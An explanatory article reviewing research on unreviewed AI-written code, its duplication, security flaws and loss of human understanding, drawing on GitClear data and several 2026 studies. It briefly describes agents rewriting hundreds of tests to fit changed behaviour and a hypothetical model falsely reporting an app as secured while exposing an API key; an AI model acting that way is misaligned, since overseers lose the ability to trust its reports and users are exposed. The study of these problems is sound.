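# Unreviewed AI-Generated Code: Maintainability, Security and the Ability to Audit It

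## What unreviewed code is and how its flaws build up

Unreviewed code is code that no person has read closely before it goes into use, even if automatic tests or AI models have checked it. It has existed for as long as programmers have worked alone or in a hurry, but AI agents have almost certainly made it more common. An agent is an AI model that works through a software task by itself, editing files, running programs, reading the results and trying again. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Over time, unreviewed code may become harder to change, security flaws may build up in it, and people may lose the ability to audit it, which means examining it well enough that an outsider has grounds to say what the program does and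 does not do.

### From the author to running software

Most teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store of every file and its history. An author, human or agent, edits a copy of the files and saves the result as a commit, which is one recorded change. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main codebase. Before any review, machines usually run the test suite, a set of automatic checks that the program must pass, and often a static analysis tool, which searches the source code for suspect patterns without running it.

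Human review comes next. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The author of the change or a tool picks one or more colleagues, who look through the changed lines and attach comments. The author answers and revises, and the reviewers then accept or reject the pull request. After the merge, the team builds a release, the version that users run. Nothing technical forces a team to work this way, so someone with the right permissions can merge a change that nobody else has opened.

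*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents now supersede human inspection, traces formal code review to Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on code inspections at IBM. Fagan's process had six stages and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Most teams today use a much lighter, informal process that runs through a web page or a desktop tool.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 Microsoft study by Bacchelli and Bird, is the standard account of what people want from this lighter kind of review. Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 developers at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code's readability and consistency was the top reason for 39%. People also wanted review to spread knowledge, so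 that more than one person understood each part of the system, and to assign responsibility. Managers spoke of making sure that nobody could "secretly" make a change that might break the code. Responsibility is still a reason to require review. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, an operating system project, require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and human responsibility.

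The results fell short of these hopes. Only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and five of the 570 concerned security. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) likewise puts security at about 1% of review comments. Comment counts are a crude measure, since one comment about a serious bug can matter as much as a hundred about formatting, but the interviews also suggested that review fell short, mainly because reviewers had trouble understanding the changes. They struggled to understand why the author had made a change, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review.

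This record supports part of the case against human review, since it suggests that a team that stops reading code may miss fewer bugs than it fears. It doesn't ease concerns about lost knowledge and responsibility. A model can flag a wrong condition in a change nobody has read, but the team still has no one who knows how that part of the system works.

### Four levels of scrutiny

"Reviewed" covers very different amounts of attention, and it helps to separate four levels:

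- **Read by a person.** Someone, either the developer who directed the agent or a colleague, has followed the change closely enough to explain it.
- **Skimmed.** Someone has glanced at the changed lines or the description and approved.
- **Checked only by tests or models.** The test suite passed, or an AI reviewer raised no objection, and no person looked.
- **Unchecked.** The change went in without even that.

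Everything below the top level counts here as unreviewed. When people wrote the code, the worst case was less serious than it sounds because the author had at least thought about the code, but an agent's change can reach users without any person having read it.

Developers move between these levels from one change to the next. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 52% said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Respondents could pick several review methods, and 56% said they inspected the changed lines, 38% relied on automated tests and 12% relied on another AI tool. Yet half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. One developer interviewed at Microsoft by Newman and colleagues said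 that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

Code review by machines alone is now an established pattern too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop AI review" for GitHub pull requests that one AI agent contributes and another reviews.

Tests catch many flaws, but only those somebody thought to test for. In *Comprehension Debt*, the engineer Osmani (2026) gives the example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it. Nobody writes a test for that because nobody thinks of it. An agent may also change what a program does and then update hundreds of tests to fit. When those tests pass, they show that the code and the tests agree, but not that either is right.

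### Three kinds of debt

Programmers describe the extra work that such shortcuts cause later as debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 report on a financial product called WyCash, writing that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt" (quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*). He later explained in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* that his team learned about its subject as it went, and that wherever the program did not match what the team now understood, the mismatch kept slowing people down. He compared this slowdown to interest. The team repaid the loan by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Borrowing was sensible because releasing early was how the team learned, but if they never repaid the loan, interest would eventually take up all their effort. Cunningham objects to the popular reading of the metaphor as permission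 to write poor code and clean it up later. He thinks code should express its author's current understanding, however partial, because otherwise nobody can refactor it.

Technical debt now refers more broadly to shortcuts in code that save effort today but make later changes harder. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes an example from CCMenu, a Mac application that displays the status of software builds. Only some of its server requests carry an access token, which is a sort of password. The right way to handle this was to mark the token as optional by adding a single question mark to its declaration. An agent instead made the token compulsory and, when that caused an error elsewhere, used an empty piece of text in place of the missing token. The program worked, but the codebase now had two ways of expressing "no token", and every place that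 made such a request needed the workaround. Agents on the same project also copied the logic for building web addresses into several places, although a shared function already existed.

Security debt consists of security flaws, known or unknown, that remain in software people are using. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, the programmer who blogs as Ayende warns that a model told to make an application secure may report success and place the product's API key in client-side code. An API key is a secret string that identifies a program to an online service, and client-side code runs on the user's own machine, where anyone can read it and copy the key. Ayende is not reporting an actual incident, but the example shows how security debt differs from Cunningham's debt, which slows development steadily. An exposed key doesn't slow development, and it may go unnoticed until a stranger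 finds it, which may never happen.

Comprehension debt, which some writers call cognitive debt, is the gap between the code a system contains and the code that any person understands. One reviewer at Microsoft told Newman and colleagues about asking code authors why they had done something a certain way and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that." In their survey, 49% of those who answered the question said that authors now fail to explain their changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said less often. Osmani argues that this debt is harder to notice than technical debt because code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test, whereas messy code visibly slows people down. Osmani also cites the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that could no longer make simple changes safely.

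The contrast is slightly overstated, because Cunningham's original idea of debt was also about understanding. He warned that if people only ever add features to a program, it eventually "simply does not contain any understanding". The developers he described started by writing down what they knew and fell behind as they learned more, whereas a team that merges an agent's change unread may start without any understanding to record.

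### A simple model of accumulation

Whether flaws build up depends on how fast they enter a codebase and how fast they leave it. Let N be the number of changes a month, f the average number of flaws in each change, and r the share of the existing flaws that the team removes each month. Then

next month's stock = stock × (1 − r) + N × f

The stock of flaws stops growing when removals equal arrivals (r × stock = N × f), so it settles at N × f / r. With 1,000 changes a month (N), 0.1 flaws per change (f) and 5% of the stock removed monthly (r), 100 flaws arrive each month and the stock settles at 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. If the team then adopts agents and makes three times as many changes, with the same number of flaws per change, the stock climbs to 6,000. If people also find and fix old flaws at half the previous rate, it climbs to 12,000.

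| | Changes a month (N) | Flaws per change (f) | Share removed monthly (r) | Stock one year later | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Three times the changes | 3,000 | 0.1 | 5% | about 3,800 | 6,000 |
| Three times the changes, half the removal rate | 3,000 | 0.1 | 2.5% | about 4,600 | 12,000 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real project. After twelve months, the two agent scenarios differ by only about a fifth, although one eventually reaches twice the level of the other. A study that follows a project for a single year could therefore easily miss a fall in the removal rate.

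Human review lowers f when a reviewer catches a flaw before the merge, and it probably raises r, because people who have read the code find and repair its flaws sooner. Tests, AI review and better models can affect the same terms. If agents wrote code with a third of the flaws per change, tripling the volume would leave the stock of flaws unchanged. So AI-written code need not decay under this model. Whether it does depends on the values of the terms, and the cases in the following sections give evidence on each.

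The model counts all flaws equally, though one exposed key can do more harm than a thousand clumsy names. It also holds f constant, which is doubtful. Doernenburg observes that a complicated codebase is harder for both humans and agents to work in, and a developer at Microsoft described AI models that repeat bad patterns from old code. Existing flaws would then lead to new ones. In the starting example, if every 1,000 flaws in the stock added 0.025 flaws to the average change, the stock would settle at 4,000 instead of 2,000. If they added 0.05, it would keep growing without limit.

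### Why nobody knows how much code goes unread

Estimating how much AI-written code goes unread requires identifying which changes AI wrote and which of those somebody read. There is currently no reliable way to do either.

AI-generated code often carries no sign of its origin, because a developer can have a model write it on a private machine and then commit it under their own name. Bodkin and colleagues searched the pull requests of 2,135 open-source repositories connected with AI and found traces of AI use in 17% of them by mid-2026, a figure they call "a floor". In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), developers surveyed in October 2025 estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed. The populations and units differ, so the gap between the two figures does not measure hidden use, but it suggests that there is a good deal of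 it. Open-source maintainers frequently judge whether code is AI-generated by how it looks. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) has a category, "Looks AI to me", for pull requests that a maintainer marked as AI-generated without giving any other reason.

An approval is also weak evidence that someone reviewed the code, because the record looks the same whether the approver read the change for an hour or for five seconds. An interviewee at Microsoft said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A careful review can also go unrecorded, since a maintainer may read a change closely and merge it without commenting.

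*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% showed some human participation. In repositories where the researchers could compare agents with human authors, a person visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on human changes. The comments classed as human review also include bare approvals like "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". Before making the comparison, the researchers had to remove 1,044 pull requests from the supposedly human set because bots or agents had made them.

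The remaining option is to ask developers. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 developers whether they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Of these, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Sonar counts only those who completely agreed when it reports that only 48% always verify. Respondents could also have taken "check" to mean running the tests. A later survey by Wu and colleagues found a similar share of careful reviewers, 52%, though the wording differs and neither group is a representative sample of all developers. Both surveys count developers rather than lines of code, so someone who merges thirty agent-written changes a day has the same weight as someone who merges two.

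## Duplicated and reused code in 623 million changes

Researchers can measure how the kinds of changes made to code have shifted as AI has spread, though they can't directly count the lines nobody has read. GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' output, has published such studies since 2024. Its latest, conducted with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the results, with comments from the study's author, GitClear chief executive Bill Harding. About a quarter of all commits were AI-assisted, and most measures of maintainability got worse.

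### What GitClear measured

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks | Repeated runs of five or more meaningful lines | up 81% |
| Moved code | Existing lines that a programmer relocates, a sign of reuse | down 70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removals of, code last touched over 12 months ago | down 74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% |
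| Error masking | Code that suppresses the signs of unexpected input | up 47% |

Moved code is the least obvious of these measures. Suppose two features need the same tax calculation. A careful programmer moves the lines from the first feature into a shared function and has both features call it. The repository's history then shows moved lines and new function calls. An author who writes the calculation again leaves only a duplicate. So the rise in duplicates and the falls in moved code and function calls probably reflect the same habit of duplicating code instead of reusing it.

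Error masking is a separate problem. When a customer's address is missing, a program can stop with an error or carry on and print a blank invoice. Carrying on looks more robust, but it hides the fault. Harding told LeadDev that maintainers later have to work out which error handling someone added for a reason and which an AI model added for convenience.

GitClear's earlier reports found similar trends. Harding (2024) analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and projected that churn would double in 2024 from its 2021 level. Churn here means code that is rewritten or deleted within two weeks of being added. The 2025 report covered 211 million changed lines. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. In 2024, copied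 code overtook moved code for the first time (GitClear, 2025).

The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. A rise from 8% to 18% is slightly more than a doubling, but GitClear also publicised an InfoWorld article that reported an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks in 2024. Blocks and lines are different units, which may explain the gap. But the eightfold figure is also hard to reconcile with a rise of only 81% in a study whose data begin in 2023. GitClear may have changed how it counts duplication or its mix of repositories. The choice of baseline also matters. LeadDev compares duplication with "pre-AI times", whereas Harding's first report used 2021 as the pre-AI baseline.

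Some of these trends may be levelling off. "It's encouraging that the duplication didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat", Harding told LeadDev. However, GitClear measures new changes, not the whole codebase. If duplication levels off at 81% above its old rate, each batch of changes will still add far more copies than before.

### One fix, five copies

Suppose a web application lets users upload files. Before saving a file, it must check that the name does not contain "../", which could let an attacker overwrite files outside the upload folder. Over several months, agents build uploads for profile pictures, invoices, support tickets, spreadsheets and backups, and they write the check from scratch each time. Then someone discovers that "%2e%2e%2f", which is "../" as encoded in web addresses, gets past the check.

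A developer searches for the check and fixes the four copies the search finds. The fifth uses different names and a different method, so the search misses it and the backup upload stays vulnerable. Every test passes because nobody wrote one for encoded names in the backup upload. The repair may even increase the risk, since anyone who can read the four fixes learns which attack to try on the fifth copy.

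If the five uploads had shared a function, one fix would have covered them all. A bad change to a shared function can break all five features at once, though people usually notice that quickly, while a missed copy can go unnoticed for years. Each extra copy also makes it less likely that every copy gets fixed. If each of five copies independently has a 95% chance of receiving the fix, all five receive it only 77% of the time.

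Those odds are invented, but older research suggests that the problem is real. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Elmar Juergens and others as evidence that inconsistent updates to copied code are a primary source of defects. According to the InfoWorld article, research links cloned blocks to between 15% and 50% more defects. This is a correlation, which could arise because hurried programmers both copy more and make more mistakes.

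### Did AI cause the trend?

GitClear's data show what changed while programmers adopted AI, but they don't establish that AI caused the changes. If all commits were the same size and the unassisted three quarters still moved code at the old rate, moved code would fall by only 25% even if AI-assisted commits never moved a line. It actually fell by 70%. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits tend to be larger, but they would have to contain at least 70% of all changed lines to explain the fall by themselves.

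Something else must therefore have contributed. Possible causes include hidden AI use, changes in the habits of people who write code by hand, and more young projects in GitClear's sample. A project that began six months ago has no code over a year old, so adding new projects would lower the legacy refactoring figure even if nobody neglected an old system.

GitClear's January 2026 study, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), compared developers with different levels of AI use over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025, using records from three AI coding tools. Regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users on a composite of output measures that included lasting code. They also copied and pasted 4.1 times as many lines, so they duplicated no more than non-users relative to their output. But they averaged 87 churned lines a week against 9 for non-users, more than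 twice as many as their higher output would account for.

Most of the output gap came from differences between the developers themselves. Heavy users were more often senior engineers or worked at startups, and Harding found that regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. The same differences could explain some of the churn, since startups tend to build prototypes and throw them away. Harding suspects that experienced developers remove duplicated code before anyone else sees it, and predicted that duplication would become more of a problem as less experienced developers started using AI during 2026.

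GitClear has a commercial interest in worries about code quality, because they help it sell code measurement. Harding concedes that its findings have been "more aligned with 'skeptics' than with 'boosters'". In the January study, however, heavy AI users produced more lasting code and more tests, which is some evidence against simple bias.

Studies by people outside the company report milder results. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined 321 Python repositories with enough commits both before and after January 2024. In the median repository, "verbosity", the share of lines that duplicate other code or match patterns of needless wordiness, rose by only 0.2 percentage points. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Sahraoui, 2026) followed 50 long-lived Java and Python projects and found no consistent rise in code similarity. These projects had fewer code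 smells (patterns that work but make code harder to understand or change) for their size in the period when agents were in use.

These results make it hard to believe that AI is degrading code everywhere at the rate the 81% figure might suggest. They don't refute GitClear's findings, though, because both studies looked at whole codebases, where a decade of older code can mask a few years of worse changes. Long-lived open-source projects may also have stricter maintainers than the average company.

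### Redundancy in agents' own code

Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test by looking at 617 pull requests that agents are known to have written in crewAI, a Python repository with a lot of agent activity. A search for identical lines would miss cases where an agent rewrote an existing function with different code, so they used a model that represents what each function does as a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and one already in the repository.

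The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. The agents' score was 1.87 times as high, which does not mean that they produced 87% more duplicates. Most of the difference lay in the middle of the scale, where two functions may be related without one being a copy of the other. The result also comes from a single repository. Reviewers did not seem bothered by the duplication. Across a larger set of Python projects, their comments were more often neutral or positive in tone on agents' pull requests than on human ones. Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers check whether the code works and overlook whether it duplicates existing code.

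*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in controlled conditions. The researchers wrote 75 chains of five tasks for five mature Python libraries, with each task building on the code the agent had left from the previous one. They ran four models in each of two agent programs, for a total of 3,000 task runs. They counted an existing function as re-implemented when new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing function relied on.

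The share of chains containing a re-implementation rose from 13.8% by the first task to 50.8% by the fifth. The share of tests that passed barely changed, so a team that looked only at test results would have missed the duplication. A chain with one duplicate counts as duplicated from then on, so a constant 13.8% chance per task would bring the figure to about 52% after five tasks. Most of the rise could therefore come from agents adding copies at a steady rate while nobody removes them, rather than from agents getting steadily worse.

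However, the agents did become less likely to reuse their own code. In the second task, they called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, but in the fifth they called only 69.1%, even though they had opened nearly all of that code. By the end, 25% to 33% of chains run with DeepSeek-v4.1-flash contained a re-implementation, compared with 57% to 69% of those run with Qwen3.7-plus.

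Agents' code also seems to accumulate copies when they start from scratch. In Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, agents wrote a program and then extended it several times, and structural duplication grew by 96%. Their main result, that agents' code is 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 human repositories, is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, about 25% of the lines in GPT 5.5's programs matched the patterns for wordiness, while only about 5% were clones.

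The evidence on whether agents' code lasts is mixed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes one study in which developers removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code but made corrective changes to it about 1.5 times as often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes from a set of 37,623 pull requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures, agents differed more from one another than from humans. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits, but those by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often.

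### If agents do the maintenance

Duplication may matter little if agents maintain the code. The usual case against it is that people find changing five copies tedious and make mistakes. An agent does not get bored and can search a large repository in seconds. It could fix all five upload checks in one session, or a team could schedule agents to find copies and merge them.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* discusses a study which found that human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI had created. That share may fall as teams hand more work to agents, but an agent still has to find each copy before fixing it. Text search works on identical copies but much less well on the reworded ones that Huang and colleagues looked for.

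Agents don't always search existing code thoroughly. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions in the original library during the first task and 35.4% during the fifth. These agents were adding features, so an agent explicitly told to fix every copy of a check might search more thoroughly. Reading extra code also adds to the cost of running an agent. In Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, the average cost of a step rose by a factor of 2.2 from start to finish, although some of that increase reflects larger programs.

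Preventing copies may be easier than finding them later. When Ma and colleagues gave one agent a short list of the functions it had already written and a note encouraging it to use them, it reused 68% of the relevant ones, up from 30% without the list. Giving it the full source code instead made no difference. Even with the list, reuse fell from 83% in the second task to 59% in the fifth.

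## What became of flaws in 302,579 AI-written commits

The harm from unreviewed code depends partly on how long its flaws last. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed individual flaws from the commit that introduced them to the latest version of each project. They found 484,366 flaws in 302,579 commits labelled as AI-written, and 22.7% of those they could track remained in that version.

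### How the study tracked a flaw

The researchers looked for AI labels on commits in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are roughly bookmarks by other users. A label could be a bot's account name, an email address belonging to an AI tool, or a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit's description. They kept commits from the five tools with more than 10,000 labelled commits each: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They dropped commits that only deleted code, and those that changed no production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. That left 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories.

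Each commit went through three steps:

1. Run static analysis on the code as it stood just before the commit, and again on the code just after it.
2. Compare the two sets of warnings. A new warning on a line that the commit changed counts as an issue that the AI introduced, and a warning that has disappeared counts as fixed.
3. Search for each introduced issue in the latest version of the repository. Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so the matching relies on the type of warning, its text and the surrounding code.

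Comparing each file before and after a commit keeps the researchers from attributing existing warnings to an AI tool. It also lets them count the warnings that AI commits remove.

### What the commits added and removed

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced an issue, but those commits were spread across 62.6% of the repositories and averaged 17.5 issues each.

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of total | Commits affected | Compared with issues fixed by AI commits |
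|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 7,069 fewer than fixed |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | More than fixed |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | About 1.5 times as many as fixed |

The most common code smell was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. This is code that catches every possible error, including errors its author never considered. It is closely related to error masking, which GitClear found was increasing.

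Correctness issues can make a program fail when it runs. About 82% of them were uses of undefined names. This count probably overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one missing definition can trigger a warning everywhere the name appears.

The security category includes both flaws that an attacker could exploit now and patterns that would become dangerous only if other code changed. Liu and colleagues describe one of each. In data-formulator, a Microsoft project, a Copilot commit inserted a table name directly into a database query, so anyone who controlled the name might have been able to add their own commands. The flaw stayed in the code for several weeks. In a project called hysteria2, another Copilot commit ran a command through the system shell. This was not necessarily exploitable, but it would have become so if an outsider's text had ever reached the command.

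AI commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. The 1.6% difference is too small to show that AI tidies code overall, but it suggests that AI commits don't only add mess. They added 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed, which implies roughly 15,000 fixes and a net addition of about 7,500 issues. Both balances probably look slightly worse than they were because the data leaves out commits that only delete code, which can remove issues but rarely add any.

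Liu and colleagues suggest that smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while fixing security issues takes more understanding of what the program does. Another possible reason is that many projects check for smells automatically, so an agent sees those warnings and clears them. If so, running a security scanner in the same way might narrow the gap.

The comparison between tools is less reliable because the paper gives two conflicting ranges for the share of commits with an issue. The abstract gives 7.5% to 14.8%, but a passage in the body gives 17.4% for Copilot to 29.1% for Gemini. The lower range is probably right, since the overall share could not be 9.1% if every tool were above 17%.

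### How long the issues lasted

The researchers grouped the issues by how long ago a commit had introduced them.

| Time since introduction | Issues tracked | Still present | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

The survival rate does not steadily decline with age. Just over 21% of the newest issues remained, compared with 22.8% of the oldest group. If issues had kept disappearing at the pace seen in the newest group, fewer than 1% would have lasted nine months. One explanation is that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest stay more or less indefinitely. That would be worse than the simple model of accumulation, in which old flaws keep disappearing at a constant rate.

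However, the four groups contain different issues, from different projects and tool versions. The older groups may once have had much higher survival rates than the newest group has now. Following a single batch of issues month by month would settle the question.

The number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but much of that growth reflects the spread of AI tools. About half of the tracked commits were less than three months old. The newest group of commits also had more tracked issues per commit than the oldest, 1.6 compared with 1.2, though newer commits may have been larger, which would explain some or all of the rise.

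In one of the paper's examples, a flaw was fixed within hours. Claude Code had rewritten the part of ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, that loads stored information about each page. The new code tried to read a file and ignored any error, so a damaged file would have left information missing, with no error message to help anyone find the cause. The title of the commit that fixed this refers to review comments from "cubic-dev-ai", apparently an automated reviewer, so review may well have caught the flaw before it reached the main codebase.

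The second example comes from Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin made a commit meant to undo accidental changes to a setting called "cache", but one function in the new code passed on a value named "cache" that it had never defined. Python does not look up a name until it runs the line, so the program would start normally and fail only when somebody used that function. The maintainer took 42 days to remove the faulty argument, although static analysis can find this kind of mistake in seconds.

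So the flaw that broke a feature outlasted the one that only hid errors. Some flaws last much longer than either. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, so the program may wait forever if the server does not answer. The request was still in the latest version the researchers checked.

### How reliable are the counts?

Two of the researchers independently checked 99 issues by hand, and 85.9% turned out to be real. At that rate, about 68,000 of the 484,366 issues would be false alarms.

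The same check suggests that the 22.7% survival rate is too low. The reported error rates imply that the software marked 45 of the 99 issues as surviving, about 39 of them correctly. It marked the other 54 as gone, but nine of those were still there. If the whole dataset had the same error rates, about 33% of issues would have survived. This correction is rough because the software marked 45% of the sample as surviving, twice the share in the full dataset. The researchers drew the sample from commits whose labels they had already verified, so many of the 99 issues may have come from the same few commits.

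An issue counts as gone if someone repaired it, but also if someone deleted or completely rewrote the file. Deleting a flaw protects users of the new version as well as repairing it would, but it doesn't show that anybody noticed the flaw. A rewritten file may also contain the same mistake in a form that the matching misses. Some issues may never have been in the main codebase. The ArchiveBox flaw probably disappeared during review of a pull request, and other commits may sit on abandoned side branches. This could explain why so many issues vanish so early. Liu and colleagues do not report how many issues disappeared in each of these ways, so the 77.3% that vanished can't be read as a repair rate.

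The AI labels also have limits. The researchers confirmed the label on 99 of 100 sampled commits (the other commit's repository was no longer available), but they checked it against the same kind of records that had supplied it. This shows that they read the labels correctly, not that AI wrote all the code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) looked more closely at the history of 325 merged pull requests that the public dataset AIDev attributes to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67% of these pull requests, humans made them all in 6%, and both contributed in 22%. The rest were unclear.

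Labels can also miss most of a product's work. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 814,522 of the roughly 933,000 agent pull requests in AIDev, but *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found only 843 commits labelled as Codex's in data up to October 2025. Codex is not among the five tools that Liu and colleagues studied. Their results therefore describe labelled AI commits, and other AI code could be better or worse.

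### Would people have done better?

Liu and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison group because commits without a label may also contain AI-written code. Their figures alone therefore cannot show whether 22.7% is a high survival rate. They cite earlier research which found that code smells in human-written code also tend to last a long time.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agents' commits with an imperfect human baseline. It also used static analysis before and after each commit, in 182 repositories to which both agents and people regularly contributed. For the same number of changed lines, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as humans and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans'. Any hidden AI use in the human group would probably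 make these gaps look smaller than they are.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* found the opposite for security. Its search for risky patterns flagged 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones from the same period. The difference was mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and keys into the code. Developers reverted, or undid after merging, 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of humans' and 14.5% of Devin's.

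The two studies may disagree partly because they covered different agents. Codex wrote about 65% of the agent pull requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, and its work had few flagged patterns. Studies that identify agents from commits include very little of Codex's work. The results also depend on whether patterns are counted per pull request or per line. The search flagged 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, but these were about eight times as large as those of the other groups. The differences between each agent and the humans were negligible per line.

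For some kinds of work, agents and humans may produce code smells at about the same rate. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 2,645 pairs of pull requests for files that describe cloud servers and other computing infrastructure. Each pair had one pull request by an agent and one by a human, from the same repository and period. Code smells appeared in 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the humans', and depended more on the task and the repository than on who wrote the change.

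Rahman and colleagues found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same repositories, so it doesn't seem to be unusually short-lived. This is not strong evidence of quality, because people may leave code alone when it works well or when nobody understands it well enough to change it.

These results make it unlikely that AI-written code is several times as flawed as human code in established open-source projects. It could still plausibly have modestly more security flaws, and the 1.51 ratio for severe warnings is the most worrying of these figures.

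Xia and Miller also have some evidence on review. Agents' lines were changed or deleted about 6% faster, relative to human lines, for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This fits the idea that review catches problems that would otherwise need fixing later. But the result was barely statistically significant, and it covers all later changes, not just repairs. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be younger or more experimental, in which case their code would change faster anyway.

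### Having agents redo old human fixes

A fairer comparison would give humans and agents the same task in the same codebase. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes to do this with work that people finished before coding agents existed. It is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before researchers collect results, making it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards to get a striking finding. It contains no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

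The plan uses a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects with about 628,000 tickets, which are bug reports and requests for changes. The researchers will select tickets that developers resolved before 2021, so the human fixes should contain no AI-generated code. For each ticket, they will restore the project to its state just before the fix and give an agent the ticket and the code, but not the human fix or the project's history. The agent will write its own fix, and the researchers will analyse the whole codebase once with the human fix and once with the agent's.

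Suppose a developer fixed a date error in 2018 by changing two lines in a shared function, and an agent given the same code and request adds a new forty-line function. Any difference in complexity or duplication then comes from the fix. In the studies that compare existing commits, a difference may instead arise because agents received easier or harder work than developers.

The researchers will run three models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, in the same agent program and compare the fixes on 110 measures of maintainability. They will also check whether the agent changed the same parts of the code as the human did. Because a fix in a different place can be just as good, people will inspect a sample of the cases where the two differ.

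To study accumulation, Coppola and colleagues will add up the differences between the paired fixes and estimate how each project would have developed if agents had made every fix. This is the least convincing part of the design. Every agent starts from code that people maintained, so the study cannot show what happens when agents build on other agents' code. If untidy code leads agents to write more untidy code, the estimate will be too low. The researchers acknowledge that adding up separate fixes ignores such interactions, and call the estimate a first approximation.

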